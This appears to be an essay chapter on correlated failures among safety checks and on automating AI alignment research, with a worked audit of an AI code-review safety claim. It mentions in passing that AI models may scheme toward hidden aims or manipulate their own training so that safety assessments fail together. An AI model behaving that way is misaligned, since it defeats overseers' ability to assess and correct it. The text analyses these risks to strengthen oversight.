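Engineers who fit two pressure sensors to a tank need to know how often both will fail. Each sensor might break on its own, or a technician might set both wrongly. The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, assumes that a fixed fraction of each sensor's failures comes from a cause that disables all of them. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most commonly used approach. If two checks each miss an error with probability p, and a fraction b of their misses has a common cause:

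chance that both miss the error ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)²

The term bp covers shared misses, and the squared term covers separate misses that happen to coincide. The table takes p as 10 percent.

| Fraction of misses shared (b) | Two checks | Three checks | Ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% | nearly 0% |
| 0.05 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
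| 0.9 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

Extra checks reduce only the squared term, so the chance of a miss never falls below bp. In this example b is also close to the error correlation between two checks, which is 0.18 when b is 0.2. In one of the studies described earlier, runs of a single AI model had correlations of about 0.9. If copies of Rosa were as alike when checking, a second copy would cut the misses only from 10 to 9 percent. The comparison is rough, because that study measured errors in estimates rather than errors that checkers overlooked.

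A weaker check can be much more useful than another copy of Rosa if its misses are unrelated to hers. Suppose a copy of Rosa misses 10 percent of errors and an outsider misses 40 percent. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 4 percent.

Engineers usually estimate b from checklists, but nobody has a comparable checklist for researchers. The one in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, has 37 questions and gives values between 1 and 10 percent for sensors. An older checklist goes as high as 30 percent for badly designed systems. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some of the scores in IEC 61508 seem arbitrary.

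Engineers distinguish root causes from coupling factors. A root cause is whatever goes wrong, such as the belief that planted flaws are a fair test. A coupling factor is whatever exposes several checks to that root cause, such as shared training, procedures or staff. Teaching Rosa about software testing before the scan might remove the root cause from every copy, but only if somebody already knows about the mistake. Sending her report to people with different training reduces the coupling and can catch mistakes that nobody has identified yet.

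### Ten papers and one assumption

Someone still has to combine the evidence from all the checks. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) explain how this could go wrong even when every researcher is honest. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to align the next. The research leads to an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming (pursuing hidden aims).

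Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Some tasks without a clear standard are still easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't define a bus. But people may be confidently wrong about how much a test on a small model reveals about a larger one. Researchers can't release a dangerous AI to see whether it does harm, so they measure substitutes, such as its honesty in tests, and must judge how much these prove. They must also choose which research directions to pursue and work out how far different results depend on each other.

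In the main example, agents write ten papers, each with evidence that a new model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and if that theory is wrong, the risk of scheming is much higher.

In an invented example, a project starts with even odds that the model is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is honest. Ten independent papers would make the odds 1,024 to 1 against scheming. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the papers' shared assumption is false, and that a scheming model would then do as well on the tests as an honest one. The odds drop to about 5 to 1, so the chance of scheming is about one in six instead of one in a thousand. More papers with the same assumption could never raise the odds above 5 to 1. Banks made a similar mistake before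 the 2008 financial crisis, when they priced bundles of mortgages using correlations from years of rising house prices. Many of the loans failed together when prices fell.

Bowkis and colleagues say that errors can be correlated because agents share training and data, human reviewers share biases, or the research shares assumptions and methods. If copies of Rosa did both the research and the reviewing, her biases would enter at both stages. Some connections are easy to find, such as two papers using the same technique. Others may appear suddenly, as when a new model learns to manipulate its own training and every paper that had ruled this out fails at the same time. A project could simplify the problem by relying on a few key papers, but it would then depend on the judgement of whoever picked them.

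The paper gives five reasons why AI agents' errors may be harder to catch than people's, and two of them apply less to an emulation. First, developers train agents to win human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people don't notice. Nobody would have trained an emulation that way, though an imitation might have been. Second, agents make mistakes that don't look human, whereas reviewers would find Rosa's more familiar. That difference also makes an AI model less likely to repeat Rosa's mistakes, so it may be a good checker of her work. The other three reasons apply to copies at least as strongly. Copies would be more alike than the members of an ordinary research team, they would write more than people could read, and after centuries of thinking time they might use arguments that nobody else could follow.

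In most sciences, further experiments eventually expose bad judgement. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) suggests that alignment research may lack tasks whose outcomes give researchers safe feedback. If so, it could be harder to automate than research that makes AI more capable.

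Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to prepare agents for these tasks. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, but this is hard to confirm if no one can judge the harder tasks. Or people could split a hard question into parts they can judge, much as HCH does, but existing schemes have no satisfactory way to combine probability estimates whose errors are correlated.

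Most of the proposed research would use problems with known answers. Experimenters could give an agent the notes and code from a finished project it hasn't heard of and see how well it continues the work. They could ask non-experts, with AI help, to judge work that experts can grade, or ask agents to predict events whose outcomes are connected. An agent could also replace a large body of papers with a few new studies that preserve the main lessons and that people would have time to read properly.

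The finished projects would suit an emulation especially well. Rosa's knowledge stops at the date of her scan, so anything other people discovered later would be a fair test for a new copy. Another proposal, in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and a second team looks for them, is less suitable because planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Rosa overlooked that possibility.

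### Reasons for more hope

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that much of the necessary research is easier to judge than "conceptual research", which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Some of the easier work aims to improve a number, and the rest resembles ordinary science, where experiments or mathematics expose mistakes. Experiments on AI models are quick and easy to repeat, so he is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental work. AI could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate the conceptual work. For example, physicists from outside string theory could try to use AI to reproduce recent string theory results that the AI hasn't seen.

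Carlsmith accepts that making the case that an AI is safe is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate. He hopes this step won't require major new ideas before AI can help with them. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, the step could go badly wrong even if it requires no new ideas, because the hard part is knowing which results depend on each other.

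Carlsmith also considers training an AI to imitate a top researcher, whom he calls Bob. If the imitation behaved like Bob even on questions whose answers nobody could check, people could trust its work because they trusted his. Carlsmith calls it a very open question whether this would work. If it did, people would also be trusting the imitation where Bob has blind spots.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) is hopeful because researchers can already measure progress in many areas of alignment. He acknowledges that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks that lack clear standards. But he thinks that decisions requiring research taste take up only a small part of researchers' time, and that AI could make up for poor taste by trying many things and repeating the most interesting results.

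A commenter on the post objects that all the work involves such judgements, including which patterns in the data to point out, and that science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes. This objection applies strongly to copies. If copies of Rosa repeat an experiment, they will find out whether the result was a fluke but will probably misinterpret it in the same way.

Chen and colleagues respond to Bowkis and colleagues by choosing problems where benchmark scores show whether a fix works. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap between the early version's safety audit score and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. This is good evidence that AI can fix known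 problems in its successors. Chen and colleagues caution that the scores only approximate safe behaviour in real use, and that the results may not extend to research that is hard to judge.

Copies of Rosa would write careful reports in the style of someone the managers had chosen to trust, so managers would probably discount those reports much less than AI research with a reputation for sloppiness. Some people doubt that AI research will make anyone overconfident, which seems plausible when the research has that reputation. Managers who know that many of a million AI-written papers are wrong, but not which ones, might give the whole collection as little weight as a few thousand human papers. The project would then waste a lot of work but wouldn't be badly misled.

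### An audit of one safety claim

Suppose forty copies of Rosa report that a new AI model catches 94 percent of serious security flaws, and recommend letting it approve short files without an engineer. They cite a test with 100 planted flaws, a proof that no code reaches customers without review, and ten supporting studies. The report has six faults:

| Fault | Check that could catch it | Check that would probably miss it |
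|---|---|---|
| One step in the proof doesn't follow | Lean | Rereading by copies who find the step obvious |
| "Reviewed" includes files on which the model ran out of time | An outsider reading the definitions | Lean |
| Planted flaws are easier to find than real ones | An experiment with real flaws | Repeating the original test |
| All ten studies use the same planted flaws | An outsider comparing their data and assumptions | Reviewing each study separately |
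| The copies are too sure of their estimates | Scored forecasts | Asking more copies |
| Attackers will adapt to the model | A security specialist trying to defeat it | An experiment with old flaws |

An outside auditor first runs the proof through Lean, which rejects the faulty step. The copies fix it within an hour. The auditor then reads the definitions, asks what happens when the model runs out of time on a file, and learns that the file goes straight to customers.

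Next, the auditor asks an AI model from another developer to list reasons the 94 percent might be misleading. The list includes the difference between planted and real flaws, which software researchers have written about for years. The auditor therefore collects 50 old programs with serious flaws that people discovered after the new model's training ended, so the model can't have learned about them. Engineers have already fixed these flaws, so a failed test harms nobody.

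Before the test, nearly all the copies give the model at least a 90 percent chance of finding more than 40 of the 50 flaws. It finds 31. Even allowing for luck, its true success rate on flaws like these is unlikely to be much above 75 percent. One bad forecast proves little about Rosa, so the auditor adds it to her record, where similar misses would show that she is overconfident. The auditor also counts the ten supporting studies as one, because they all used the original planted flaws.

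The old flaws were mostly accidents. An attacker who knew the model approved short files could spread a flaw across several of them, so that each file looked harmless. A specialist the company hired to get bad code past the model would probably try this. If the specialist also thought only about accidental flaws, the audit would miss the problem, and the company might not find out until after an attack.
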